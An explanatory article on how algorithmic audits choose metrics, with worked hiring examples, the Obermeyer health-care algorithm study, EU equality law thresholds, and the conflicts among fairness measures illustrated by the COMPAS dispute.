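# Metrics in algorithmic auditing: what can be measured, and how auditors and regulators choose

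## What an audit metric is and who asks for one

An algorithmic audit is an independent check of an AI system against stated expectations, made so that someone can be held accountable for the result. Auditors have examined tools that screen job applicants, social media feeds, software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend and, more recently, the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Many audits depend on an audit metric, which is a number that an auditor computes from data about the system, using a stated rule, to support a conclusion about the system. Examples include the share of female applicants whom a hiring tool puts forward and the share of dangerous requests that a chatbot answers.

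*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of "an identified audit target" against "articulated expectations", with the aim of accountability. Because the assessment must be independent, engineers cannot audit a system they built themselves, though a separate team in the same company can. The target has to be a specific system, ideally one in real use, so a paper that trains a toy model to demonstrate a fairness problem does not count. An audit also needs an expectation to hold the system to and some prospect of consequences, which rules out much academic work on fairness in the abstract. The organisation whose system the auditor examines is called the auditee.

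Not everyone uses the word this strictly. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) quotes a recent MIT Press book that defines an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" for an AI system, which leaves out independence. The word is even vaguer in statutes. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* says that legislators who write "audit" may mean a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous review by outsiders who have the relevant data.

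### Who carries out the audit

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, sorts audits by the auditor's relationship to the company being audited. A company's own staff carry out first-party audits, contractors carry out second-party audits, and people with no contractual relationship to the company carry out third-party audits. Staff have the best access but seldom publish their findings. In one exception, Amazon made headlines in 2018 for abandoning a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. Third-party auditors can publish what they like but struggle to get the information they need for a thorough investigation.

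Auditors hired by the company they audit are neither fully internal nor fully independent. The researchers Wilson and Mislove inspected the code that the company pymetrics uses to screen job candidates, and tested it on deliberately biased data. They published their full method and results. But pymetrics had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors, so when the company marketed the work as a "third-party audit", many researchers objected in an open letter.

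Researchers use these labels inconsistently. Birhane and colleagues call anyone with a contract an internal auditor, including the "independent" auditor that the EU's Digital Services Act requires for large platforms. Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, describes the same arrangement as third-party auditing. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, reserve "third party" for ostensibly independent bodies engaged to do an audit, and note that investigations by journalists and academics, however influential, are not conventionally considered audits. The most workable definition is probably close to the one in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), where a third-party auditor is outside the customer–supplier relationship, belonging to neither the auditee nor its customers. A firm can meet that definition and still be paid by the auditee, so anyone reading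 an audit has to check separately who paid for it.

Regulators can use legal powers to inspect a system, while other auditors depend on an invitation or on what they can see from outside. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) distinguishes regulatory inspections from bias audits, which test for one kind of problem. In an inspection, the regulator checks whether the system complies with a body of rules, which usually requires several methods. Such inspections are still uncommon. Groves writes that Australia's competition commission and the Netherlands Court of Audit can audit certain algorithms but have done so sparingly.

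In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine industries. They describe public bodies as independent but slow to move resources around. Auditors chosen by the company they audit are more flexible, but they have a reason to be lenient because they want the company to choose them again.

### Fixed criteria and open questions

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* uses the term "criterion audit" for an audit that checks a system against a public set of conditions known before the audit starts. Each condition must be precise enough for the auditor to say unambiguously whether the evidence satisfies it, and the audit reaches a definite outcome such as pass or fail. An exploratory audit starts from a concern, for instance that a video platform steers teenagers towards harmful material, and the auditor decides what to measure during the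 audit.

Researchers disagree about whether exploratory evaluations count as audits. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) holds that auditing by definition requires a predefined baseline, while Stein and colleagues count exploratory evaluations as audits. Birhane and colleagues include both exploration and evaluation against a standard in one process. Auditors first discover which harms to look for, then choose the standard, which may be as vague as a list of ethical principles or as exact as a numerical cut-off. They then analyse performance and communicate the results.

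The history of face recognition testing shows why the first step should not be skipped. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tested commercial face recognition software, but for years it did not measure differences between demographic groups. Raji and colleagues credit an outside study, *Gender Shades*, with prompting NIST to start. Until then, NIST's test had missed that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Measuring overall performance could not have revealed this disparity, however accurate or frequent the measurements were.

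An auditor who explores the data before choosing a metric can pick the one that makes the strongest story, and two such audits of the same system may not be comparable. External auditors mostly choose their own methods, and they often face scepticism about them, some of it fair, once they publish.

### The parts of a metric

Suppose an employer uses a tool that reads CVs and forwards some applicants to a recruiter. An auditor wants to know whether the tool treats applicants from groups A and B alike. Any metric for that question has six parts.

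The property is what the auditor records about each case, here whether the tool forwarded the applicant. The unit is what counts as one case, such as a person or an application. The two give different totals if some people apply more than once. The population is the set of cases the figure describes, such as everyone who applied for the employer's New York jobs last year. The comparison is between one group's result and that of another group or the whole pool. The statistic is the formula that turns the records into a number, such as a ratio of two rates. The threshold is the value at which the auditor's conclusion changes.

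The table illustrates the arithmetic with invented counts for 1,000 people who each submitted one application. "Qualified" means that the person could do the job, which is assumed to be known.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and forwarded (true positives) | 200 | 120 |
| Qualified but rejected (false negatives) | 50 | 30 |
| Unqualified but forwarded (false positives) | 50 | 70 |
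| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives) | 200 | 280 |
| All applicants | 500 | 500 |

Five basic rates follow from these counts, and most audit metrics that compare groups use one or more of them.

| Rate | How to compute it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | all forwarded ÷ all applicants | 50% | 38% |
| Base rate | all qualified ÷ all applicants | 50% | 30% |
| True positive rate | qualified and forwarded ÷ all qualified | 80% | 80% |
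| False positive rate | unqualified and forwarded ÷ all unqualified | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | qualified and forwarded ÷ all forwarded | 80% | 63% |

The usual statistic in US hiring is the impact ratio, which divides a group's selection rate by the selection rate of the group selected most often. For group B it is 38 ÷ 50, or 0.76. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, meaning an unacceptable exclusionary effect on a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The tool therefore has a problem by this metric. But in both groups, a qualified applicant has an 80% chance of going forward and an unqualified applicant has a 20% chance, so an auditor who compared true or false positive rates would find no disparity. A recruiter who looked at precision, the share of forwarded applicants who are qualified, would find it lower for group B.

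Changing the comparison group can change the outcome even when the statistic, the tool and the applicants stay the same. Groves's definition of the impact ratio allows the denominator to be the selection rate of the full population instead of that of the most selected group. The tool forwards 440 of the 1,000 applicants, or 44%, and 38 ÷ 44 is about 0.86, which clears the threshold.

The rates also require different information. An auditor can compute selection rates from the tool's log and each applicant's group. The other four rates require a judgement about who was qualified. All of them except precision require that judgement even for applicants the tool rejected, and the employer usually never finds out whether those applicants were qualified.

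### From outside studies to legal duties

Algorithm auditing began in academic and civil society research and took some of its methods from audit studies, which social scientists had long used. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, credits Christian Sandvig and colleagues with the first overview of methods, published in 2014. The methods they list include reading a system's code, collecting its outputs, using computer programs to pose as users, and paying real users to test the system. Bandy found 62 audits of public systems that reported well-defined outcome metrics. Of these, 29 dealt mainly with distortion, such as whether a search engine favours certain news outlets, and 21 with discrimination. Few of the 62 audits examined a system's code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which uses a partial release of that platform's code, reports that the vast majority of platform audits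 still infer an algorithm's behaviour from its outputs.

The best-known early audit was by journalists at ProPublica, who in 2016 analysed risk scores that the company Northpointe sold for predicting which defendants would reoffend. The scores falsely flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders at higher rates than white defendants. ProPublica was comparing false positive rates, as in the table above, except that a "positive" here was an undesirable outcome.

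Work of this kind multiplied, and Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies and related papers from 2018 to 2022 alone, in a search they do not consider exhaustive. Raji and colleagues recount that some outside audits led to lawsuits, congressional hearings and the redesign or withdrawal of products, but Birhane and colleagues describe concrete impact as fairly uncommon. Companies could ignore a damning audit, which is one reason campaigners turned to legislators.

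New York City acted first, and since July 2023 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit and publish the results. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo regular independent audits. The EU's AI Act, which sets rules for high-risk systems, includes requirements that *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) classes as technical, legal and ethical auditing. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Of the three, only Illinois requires third-party audits, yearly from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

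These authorities care about fair access to work, the safety of children online, or protection from a catastrophe, but data files don't record these directly, and an auditor can only compute quantities. Somebody therefore has to decide which quantity will represent each right or harm, and that decision can be wrong even if every calculation is correct. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-analysis software, cites research on New York's hiring law in which audits could meet the legal requirements and still assess bias incompletely. Such an audit can lend credibility to a bad system.

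There is no agreement on who should choose the metrics. British regulators, in the DRCF's *Algorithmic audit*, list as an open question what standards algorithmic systems should be assessed against. Groves wants policymakers to develop metrics for each region and each risk, but accepts that some risks can't be reduced to a metric. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, would let auditors define the metrics, because an auditor who only validates the approach a company has already chosen will miss whatever that approach leaves out. Illinois has given much of the choice to the companies. Its auditors will check each developer against the safety framework that the developer wrote, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out.

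## From a right or a harm to something that can be measured

An auditor can get from a concern, such as fair access to health care, to a metric in five steps:

1. Name who suffers the harm and how.
2. Find out what the law requires someone to show, if a law applies.
3. State the construct, which is the thing the auditor wants to know about but cannot observe directly, such as medical need.
4. Pick a proxy, which is an observable quantity that stands in for the construct.
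5. Write down the assumptions that connect the proxy to the harm.

An auditor who begins with whatever data are available goes straight to the fourth step. A well-known American case shows what can go wrong.

### One case, from harm to proxy

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so they use algorithms to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. At the hospital studied, a risk score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it. Scores that are too low could harm sick patients, and the worry is that too many of those patients are Black.

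The hospital was American, but EU law illustrates the legal step well because its definitions are explicit. If a European hospital used the same algorithm, a claim would probably be one of indirect discrimination, because the algorithm did not take race as an input. Indirect discrimination occurs when an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage compared with other people, without an objective justification. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) explains that the claimant first needs enough evidence to raise a presumption of discrimination. The hospital would then have to rebut it, or show that the practice serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means. The auditor's metric therefore has to measure a disadvantage, in this case missing out on care, and compare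 Black patients with others in a similar situation.

Patients are in a similar situation if they have a similar need for extra care, so need is the construct. The health systems want to enrol the patients who would benefit most from the programme, but each patient's benefit is hard to estimate, so they assume that those with the greatest needs will benefit most.

The developer trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year, using cost as a proxy for need. The researchers needed a different proxy to test that choice, so they counted each patient's active chronic conditions and supported the count with test results such as blood pressure and blood sugar. Their main metric was the difference in the average number of conditions between Black and White patients with the same risk score. If the algorithm treated need alike in both groups, the difference would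 be zero.

### What the researchers found

The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same risk score.

When the researchers measured the problem by cost, it almost disappeared. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and care for White patients $4,995. An auditor who checked only whether the algorithm predicted cost, its target, equally well for both groups would have passed it.

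The two results fit together because the health system spent less on Black patients who were just as ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination by doctors and lower trust in the health system. The better an algorithm predicts cost in such a system, the more it will understate Black patients' needs.

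The fifth step is to write down what the conclusion depends on. For this study, the list might look like this.

| Assumption | Evidence in the study |
|---|---|
| The patients with the greatest needs gain most from the programme | None: the researchers took this over from the health systems |
| Patients who need more care cost more | True on average, but not equally true for Black and White patients |
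| The number of recorded conditions reflects need | Blood tests and blood pressure point the same way |
| The programme had not itself altered the health data | Several checks ruled out a large effect |
| Hospital records classify race well enough | Patients reported their own race, but the method cannot separate people with several identities |

The third assumption may be slightly wrong in a predictable direction. A condition usually enters the record only after a patient sees a doctor, so if Black patients have worse access to care, more of their illnesses will be missing from the count. The true gap would then be larger than the measured one. Writing the assumption down lets a reader work out whether an error would make the measured gap too large or too small.

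### What the 46.5 per cent figure means

The most quoted result is a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the share of Black people among the patients whom the algorithm automatically put forward. The abstract calls this the "percentage of Black patients receiving additional help", which is easy to misread as the share of all Black patients who were getting help.

The second figure comes from a simulation. The researchers compared a White patient above the 97th percentile with a Black patient below it and swapped them if the White patient was healthier. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. By then, 46.5% of the patients above the cutoff were Black.

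Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute the rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the simulation did not change what the algorithm predicts. The researchers who ran the simulation tested that change in a separate experiment and found a smaller effect. They trained three new models on the hospital's data, each with a different target, and looked at who landed in the top 3% of risk.

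| What the model predicted | Black share of the highest-risk group |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The swap had an advantage over all three models because it used patients' actual health in the year in question, which a model has to forecast. So 46.5% measures how large the disparity was, and a hospital should not expect to reach that figure by retraining a model.

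Changing the target still helped a great deal. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors' discretion had corrected little by comparison, since Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, against 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each risk band.

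### Two tools for mapping interests and rights

The health-care study dealt with one harm to one group, but most systems affect several groups in several ways, so an auditor needs a method for deciding which metrics matter to whom. Brown, Davidovic and Hasan (2021), in *The algorithm audit*, propose a table they call a relevancy matrix. The auditor first describes how people use the system, then lists everyone it could affect and their interests. Separately, the auditor assesses the system on a set of metrics covering bias, effectiveness, transparency, security, and direct impacts such as potential for abuse. They count as metrics some features that an auditor can only describe in words. The matrix records how much a poor result on each metric would threaten each interest.

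Their example is software that grades students' essays. For two of the students' interests and two metrics, the matrix looks like this.

| Student's interest | Societal bias | Transparency of data use and collection |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Low relevance | High relevance |
| Non-discrimination | High relevance | Medium relevance |

Transparency has some relevance to discrimination because the vendor might use students' essays to update the software, which could compound an existing bias. A warning appears wherever the system does badly on a highly relevant metric. Brown and colleagues want auditors to judge relevance without knowing how the system performed, so that separate teams can assess relevance and performance, and auditors can reuse the relevance ratings for similar systems.

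The matrix can show that bias matters to a patient's interest in fair treatment, but not how to measure it. Brown and colleagues suggest checking whether a group gets systematically higher or lower scores. In the health-care data, the average Black patient was at the 52nd percentile of risk and the average White patient at the 50th. High scores bring extra care, so this check would have suggested that the algorithm slightly favoured Black patients. Their disadvantage appears only when the auditor compares equally sick people, so the auditor has to define the construct before choosing a metric.

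A more recent tool starts from legal rights. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million EU users to assess their negative effects on fundamental rights, but it does not specify a method. *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) offers a decision tree with eight stages. In the first two, the assessor establishes whether the Act applies and what the platform is for. The assessor then divides the platform into subsystems, such as the recommender or the content moderation system, and lists who each one affects, including people who never use the platform.

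The fifth stage follows the test that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights sets for any limit on a right. For each subsystem, group and right, the assessor answers four questions:

- Does the subsystem interfere with the right?
- Does the interference have a basis in law, including clear and public rules?
- Does it pursue a legitimate aim?
- Is it proportionate, or would something less restrictive achieve the same aim?

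In the sixth stage, the assessor rates how severe, widespread, lasting and reversible the interference is, along with its effects on people's well-being and finances. The last two stages produce a report and a diagram. The report presents the severity of a risk separately from the strength of the evidence for it. A single score would not show, for example, that a platform's effect on children was both grave and poorly documented.

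These ratings are structured judgements on which assessors may disagree. Sekwenz and colleagues had an AI model play different institutions and work through the tree for a scenario about AI-generated sexualised images of real people. On a five-point scale for interference with non-discrimination, the simulated platform compliance team gave a 2 and the simulated campaign group a 5. The compliance team also rated "financial loss" as serious, possibly because its rating covered the platform's losses rather than the users'. As the researchers acknowledge, simulated answers are not evidence of how real institutions would behave, but they do help identify wording that needs tightening. Experts reviewed the tool in three workshops, but it has not yet been used in a real audit.

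### Whether equality law can become a formula

Both tools leave the final judgement to a person. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) argues that EU equality law makes this unavoidable. A claimant has to show that a harm has occurred or is likely, that it falls significantly on a protected group, and that it is disproportionate compared with its effect on others in a similar situation. Judges decide what each of these means in each case, an approach the paper calls contextual equality.

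The choice of comparison group is one example. If someone claims that Amazon's hiring discriminates, the relevant population could be everyone the job advert might have reached, everyone who applied, or only the qualified applicants. EU law has no general rule for choosing among them.

There is no fixed threshold either. The EU's Court of Justice usually relies on phrases such as "considerably more" or "far more", and the figures it does use are hard to combine into a rule. In one case the Court found discrimination where 80% of the people affected were women. In another, an adviser to the Court thought that 60% would probably be "quite insufficient". In *Seymour-Smith*, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a condition for compensation after dismissal, and the Court did not think the difference looked considerable. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.89, which would also pass the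 American four-fifths rule. But 22.6% of men and 31.1% of women failed the condition, so women were over a third more likely to fail it. The threshold can also drop when a disparity has persisted for years, and the European Court of Human Rights, a separate court, has lowered it for minorities such as Roma.

Wachter and colleagues think this flexibility is deliberate and worth keeping. In their view, a developer who builds a single fairness metric and cut-off into a system takes over a decision that belongs to the courts. But they also warn that vague law lets companies pick whichever metric makes them look best. They therefore want to standardise the evidence and leave its interpretation to judges, and they propose reporting conditional demographic disparity as a baseline statistic in every case. So despite the title of their article, they support measurement.

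Weerts and colleagues largely agree. They say that a developer who asks what value of a metric makes a system lawful will usually get some version of "it depends" as an answer. But they think a principle in the case law helps clarify what it depends on. In a case about cuts to large pensions, which mostly affected older men, the Court's adviser reasoned that any such effect merely reflected men's higher earnings and more senior jobs, and that the cuts did not worsen an existing inequality. Weerts and colleagues conclude that an auditor should ask whether a disparity reinforces structural inequality rather than aim for a precise threshold.

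This is probably a better guide than any single percentage, though it is demanding to apply because the auditor needs evidence about society as well as the system. Weerts and colleagues also concede that the Court has not applied the principle consistently. In the health-care case, the principle would point towards a problem, since the algorithm turned past underspending on Black patients into less help in future. It would also undermine the hospital's most obvious defence, that the algorithm was accurate. A court might accept accuracy as a justification for a disparity, but Weerts and colleagues point out that accuracy means little if the data are a biased measure of what matters.

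An auditor should therefore report the disparity, the comparison group and the reasons for choosing that group, but should not declare the system lawful.

### Evidence for what resists a number

Some rights are difficult to turn into a metric. The rights to be treated with dignity, to have a fair hearing and to contest a decision all depend on how an institution deals with a person. An auditor can count hearings but cannot tell from the count whether the official listened or had the power to change the outcome.

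Courts are used to judging discrimination without numbers. Wachter and colleagues list four kinds of evidence, any one of which can be enough to establish a disadvantage under EU equality law: statistics, a common-sense assessment of the rule, situation testing with matched applicants (which some courts may not admit) and inference from circumstances. In 2022 a Dutch student complained that her university's exam software often failed to recognise her face, apparently because of her dark skin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in an interim judgment that her experience and published research on face recognition were together enough to require the university to prove that it had not broken the law.

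Process records, such as design documents, decision logs and case files, can show how a decision came about. The Dutch tax administration used Dutch citizenship as a factor in an algorithm that scored the risk of childcare benefit fraud. The country's data protection authority could see from this design that people without Dutch nationality might get higher scores and more scrutiny. It also noted that the administration could have used a factor closer to the actual conditions for the benefit, such as lawful residence. But the auditee writes and controls these records. Parents who requested their files in the benefits scandal received page after page of blacked-out text. Even complete records may show only that a step took place. An official may have clicked "reviewed" without thinking about the case.

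Interviews can fill some of that gap. A rejected applicant can say that the letter was incomprehensible or that nobody answered the phone, and a caseworker can say whether overruling the system is realistic. But the auditor hears only from people who can be found and are willing to talk. Many affected people may not know that an algorithm was involved, and staff may be reluctant to criticise their employer. Interviews work well for finding problems and learning how they arise, but they don't reliably show how common those problems are.

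Appeal outcomes are easier to misuse because they look more like ordinary data. Suppose a system rejects 1,000 people, 20 appeal and 10 succeed. The success rate is 50%, but this does not mean half of all rejections were wrong, because the people who appealed may have had unusually strong cases. If the appeal body is reliable, the auditor knows that at least 10 rejections were wrong, but knows very little about the 980 that were not appealed. A low number of appeals is just as ambiguous, because people may be satisfied or may not know that they can appeal.

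Auditors can assess the ability to contest a decision more easily if they break it into parts. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to verify that people can get the relevant information, challenge the data, reach a responsible human and receive a remedy in time. An auditor could follow a sample of appeals from start to finish and record how long each took and whether the person handling it had authority to reverse the decision. Waiting time is a good metric. Someone has to read the reply to judge whether it engaged with the person's argument, and a written assessment will be more informative than a score out of five.

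### When the objective is the problem

A more basic objection to measuring a system is that its objective may be wrong. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit that begins after an institution has settled on an objective may certify an unequal policy "with impressive technical documentation". In a 2020 *Nature* commentary, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint for their students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus made a similar point. They write that a more accurate model for predictive policing would leave many of the ethical concerns about the criminal legal system unsolved and could hide structural ones. They consider it a warning sign when a characteristic such as ethnic origin influences nearly every piece of information that a model could use.

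The health-care study partly supports the objection. Auditors who accepted cost as the objective would have approved the algorithm. But the researchers also used measurement to show that the objective was a bad one, and their findings persuaded the manufacturer to work on a replacement. They could do this because they used a different proxy for need than the developer did. An auditor who tests a system only against its own target can't show that the target is wrong.

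In that case, counting chronic conditions still could not determine how a hospital should weigh savings against need, or whether it should ration nurses' time by algorithm at all. The programme existed partly to save money, and predicting cost was a reasonable choice for that purpose. Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit of a consequential system to identify who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered and what would happen without the system. Auditors can answer these questions without a metric, but they need a mandate that lets them conclude that nobody should use the system, however well it scores.

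## Choosing a measure of disparity between groups

An auditor who knows what to measure about each person still has to decide how to compare the groups. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) lists eleven disparity measures that researchers have proposed as conditions of fairness. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect system will always fail some of these measures, so the outcome of an audit can depend on which one the auditor chooses.

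### The main measures

The table lists seven common measures for a hiring tool. TPR and FPR stand for the true and false positive rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) is another name for precision.

| Measure | Condition for groups A and B | Outcome data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | selection rate(A) = selection rate(B) | None |
| Equal opportunity | TPR(A) = TPR(B) | Who was qualified, including among the rejected |
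| Equalised odds | TPR(A) = TPR(B) and FPR(A) = FPR(B) | Whether every applicant was qualified |
| Predictive parity | PPV(A) = PPV(B) | Whether each selected applicant was qualified |
| Calibration within groups | among people with score s, a share s is qualified, in A and in B, for every s | Whether people at every score were qualified |
| Conditional demographic disparity | average disparity within comparable subgroups = 0 | None, but the subgroups need a justification |
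| Paired test | decision(x, A) = decision(x, B) for each application x | None |

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, doesn't use data on who was qualified, so errors in that data can't distort it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that it resembles the US legal concept of disparate impact. But an auditor who relies on it alone assumes that any difference in recorded qualifications between groups is either wrong or irrelevant. If the difference is real, even a tool that made no mistakes would fail the test.

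*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines equalised odds and a less demanding measure, equal opportunity. Both measures treat the recorded outcome as correct. If the record comes from managers who underrated group B, a tool can have equal error rates and still repeat the managers' bias.

Predictive parity and calibration concern what a user can infer from a decision or a score. A calibrated score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of being qualified, whichever group the applicant belongs to. Both measures also depend on the recorded outcome. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a particular cut-off. For example, if the cut-off is 0.5 and most selected applicants from group A score 0.9 while most from group B score 0.6, precision will be higher for A.

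Conditional demographic disparity is the statistic that Wachter and colleagues want courts to see in every case. The auditor divides people into comparable subgroups, for instance by the job they applied for. In each subgroup i, the disparity Dᵢ is group B's share of the rejected applicants minus its share of the selected ones. The overall figure weights each subgroup by its size:

CDD = Σ (nᵢ ÷ n) × Dᵢ

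Suppose an employer uses a tool to fill two jobs. For the first, 80 people from group A and 20 from group B apply, and the tool selects half of each group. For the second, 20 from A and 80 from B apply, and it selects a tenth of each. Overall, it selects 42% of group A and 18% of group B, which looks unfair to group B. But within each job, group B makes up the same share of the rejected as of the selected, so the conditional disparity is zero. That would reassure an auditor if applicants chose freely between the jobs, but not if the employer had steered group B towards the job that was harder to get. An auditor who relies on this statistic assumes that the characteristic used to divide people, here the job they applied for, is a legitimate reason for different results. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) points out that the opposite error is also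 possible, because a system with equal group averages may still rank one group lower among people whose relevant characteristics are identical.

In a paired test, the auditor submits the same application twice and changes only the sign of group membership, such as the name on a CV. The test needs no outcome data and gives clear evidence of direct discrimination. It can miss indirect discrimination, because a different name leaves the applicant's address and schooling unchanged. COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, doesn't use race as an input, so it would pass a test that changed only the defendant's race.

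### A worked example

*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) gives an example with two groups of 100 applicants, in which 50 applicants in group A and 20 in group B are qualified. If a tool has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in both groups, it selects 40 of the 50 qualified applicants and 5 of the 50 unqualified ones in group A. In group B, it selects 16 of the 20 qualified applicants and 8 of the 80 unqualified ones.

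Now suppose the employer wants 30 people from each group, and the tool always selects qualified applicants before unqualified ones. The table compares the two policies.

| | Equal error rates: A | Equal error rates: B | Equal selection: A | Equal selection: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 45 | 24 | 30 | 30 |
| Qualified among them | 40 | 16 | 30 | 20 |
| Selection rate | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
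| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The first policy satisfies equalised odds but fails demographic parity and predictive parity, while the second satisfies only demographic parity. The second policy rejects 20 qualified applicants from group A and selects 10 unqualified ones from group B, even though the tool identifies qualified applicants without error.

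Whether that is unfair depends on whether group B really has only 20 qualified people. If past discrimination made good applicants look unqualified on paper, some of those ten may be able to do the job, and equal selection corrects for that error in the data. If the count of 20 is right, equal selection needs another justification, such as making up for unequal access to training.

### Why the measures conflict

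Better engineering would not remove this conflict entirely, and a short derivation shows why. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The tool correctly selects TPR × p × N people and wrongly selects FPR × (1 − p) × N. By the definition of precision, the number wrongly selected divided by the number correctly selected is (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. Therefore

[FPR × (1 − p)] ÷ [TPR × p] = (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

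which rearranges to

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × TPR

For group A under the first policy, the right-hand side is 1 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1. For group B, it is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1. The first term depends only on the base rate, so if the base rate differs between the groups, at least one of the other quantities normally has to differ too.

Suppose the auditor wants group B to have the same precision as group A while keeping both true positive rates at 0.8. The formula gives group B a false positive rate of 0.25 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.025. The tool could then select only 2 of the 80 unqualified applicants in group B, compared with 5 of the 50 in group A. So equal opportunity and predictive parity can both hold, as *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes, but the false positive rates then differ.

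Chouldechova published this formula and concluded that predictive parity is incompatible with equal error rates when base rates differ. At about the same time, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Their three conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that people who have the property being predicted get the same average score in both groups, and that people who don't have it also get the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. For yes-or-no decisions, the formula allows one more exception. A tool with no false positives can have equal error rates and equal precision even if it misses some qualified people, but few real tools come close to having no false positives.

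Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds for a different reason. The selection rate is TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), so if both groups have the same error rates, their selection rates differ by (TPR − FPR) times the gap in base rates. In the example, the difference is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, or 0.45 against 0.24. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) shows that this difference disappears only when TPR equals FPR. A tool with equal TPR and FPR selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate.

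*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) reports that researchers studying educational and employment tests had found conflicts like these by the 1970s. The conflicts became widely known through a dispute about criminal justice.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the next two years, and counted any score above 4 as higher risk. The percentages below follow from its published counts.

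| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, as recorded | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called the tool biased because its error rates differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups, and other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were calibrated. Northpointe also said the tool served its customers well. ProPublica answered that those customers were mainly judges, and that the tool looked very different to the defendants it had wrongly classified.

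Each side had correctly computed a different measure. The formula shows how much of the gap in false positive rates comes from the difference in base rates. If COMPAS had matched its precision and true positive rate for white defendants among Black defendants, its false positive rate would still have been about 38% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Northpointe could not have closed the gap without giving up equal precision or missing many more Black reoffenders.

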